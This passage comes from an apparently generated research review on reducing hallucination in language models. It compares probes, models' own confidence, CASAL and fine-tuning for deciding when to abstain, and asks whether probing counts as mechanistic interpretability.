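In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), which includes newer commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 7.3% of its test questions. If the probe from the Model A example caught the same share of wrong answers and wrongly flagged the same share of right ones, it would flag about 41 wrong answers and 62 right ones per 1,000 questions. Its precision would fall from 85% to 40%, so most of the answers it withheld would be right. It would still halve the error rate among attempted questions.

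A model's own confidence is sometimes a strong alternative to a probe for deciding when to abstain. When Sonnet 4.6 answered only the 30% of questions it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 92.7% to 98.7%. GPT-5.4's rose from 92.4% to 96.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence hardly helped, and DeepSeek-R1's was misleading, with accuracy of 85.3% on all questions but 11.3% on the tenth it was most confident about. A probe might be most useful for models like these last two, but outsiders can test that only where the weights are public.

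### Which controls each method had

Each comparison in the table used the same model for both methods. "Equal abstention" means that the methods declined to answer about the same share of questions, or were restricted in some equivalent way.

| Method | Rival | Same labels | Equal abstention | Equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-Time Intervention | Fine-tuning, solved examples | Yes | No | No |
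| DoLa | Entropy threshold | No | Partly, through the 97% rule | No |
| Capped DPO | Ordinary DPO | Yes | Not applicable | Yes |
| Entity probes, detection | Entropy, self-evaluation | Mostly no | Not applicable | No |
| Entity probes, abstention | Normal answering | No | No | No |
| CASAL | Three kinds of fine-tuning | Yes | Nearly, on TriviaQA | No |
| Training on probe scores | Fine-tuning | Yes | No | No |
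| Probe that triggers search | The model's own judgement | No | Similar number of tool calls | Roughly |

CASAL and supervised fine-tuning happened to abstain at nearly the same rate, which makes them easier to compare. The model knew about 73% of the TriviaQA web questions that Yang and colleagues used. CASAL declined about 27% of all the questions and supervised fine-tuning about 28%. For every 1,000 questions, CASAL attempted about 87 that the model did not know, compared with 96 for fine-tuning, and both methods got about 90% of the known questions right. In a separate TriviaQA comparison in the same paper, CASAL got 95.3% of known questions right and supervised fine-tuning 92.5%, although the margins of error overlap. CASAL's advantage is therefore probably real but small. CASAL also used less compute in training, which counts in its favour.

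### Whether a probe counts as mechanistic

Even if a probe beat every other method under these conditions, mechanistic research might not deserve the credit, because anyone with labelled answers can train a probe without knowing how the model produces a false answer.

Prasad and colleagues treat probing as a standard interpretability technique. They argue that if a probe predicts a concept across many contexts, the hidden states carry information about that concept, and one can read the probe's output as the model's degree of belief. To make the stronger claim that the model uses this information, they require that changing the hidden states also changes what the model does.

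Obeso and colleagues use "mechanistic interpretability" more narrowly, applying it to the research on familiarity features and Claude's refusal pathway, and they describe their own probes as classifiers. The distinction matters because a feature can help detect unfamiliar names while having little natural influence on abstention, as Che and Li found in Gemma.

The narrower usage seems better for deciding what has reduced hallucination. The probes in *Features as Rewards* are not explanations in any useful sense. The probe that finds claims is a four-layer transformer, the same type of network as a language model, and nobody has explained how it works. Prasad and colleagues reply in effect that their probes are very simple compared with the language models that usually supply rewards, and that the useful features are already present in Gemma. Researchers could test the second point by training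 the same networks on the same labels with only the text and token probabilities as input. Any drop in accuracy would show how much the hidden states contribute.

To credit a mechanism, researchers would also need to test whether a probe placed at the layer and token it predicts generalises better than one placed by trying every layer. Mechanistic research has a somewhat better claim to credit for CASAL than for most probes, since CASAL relies on the finding that steering along a particular direction changes whether a model abstains. But CASAL needs only the average hidden states for known and unknown questions, not an account of the circuit that connects those states to a refusal.

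Developers give interpretability a modest role in their own explanations. Anthropic attributes Claude's refusals to training, and OpenAI attributes hallucinations to tests that reward guessing. Yang and colleagues, who developed CASAL at Meta, present it as a promising step toward use in production systems.
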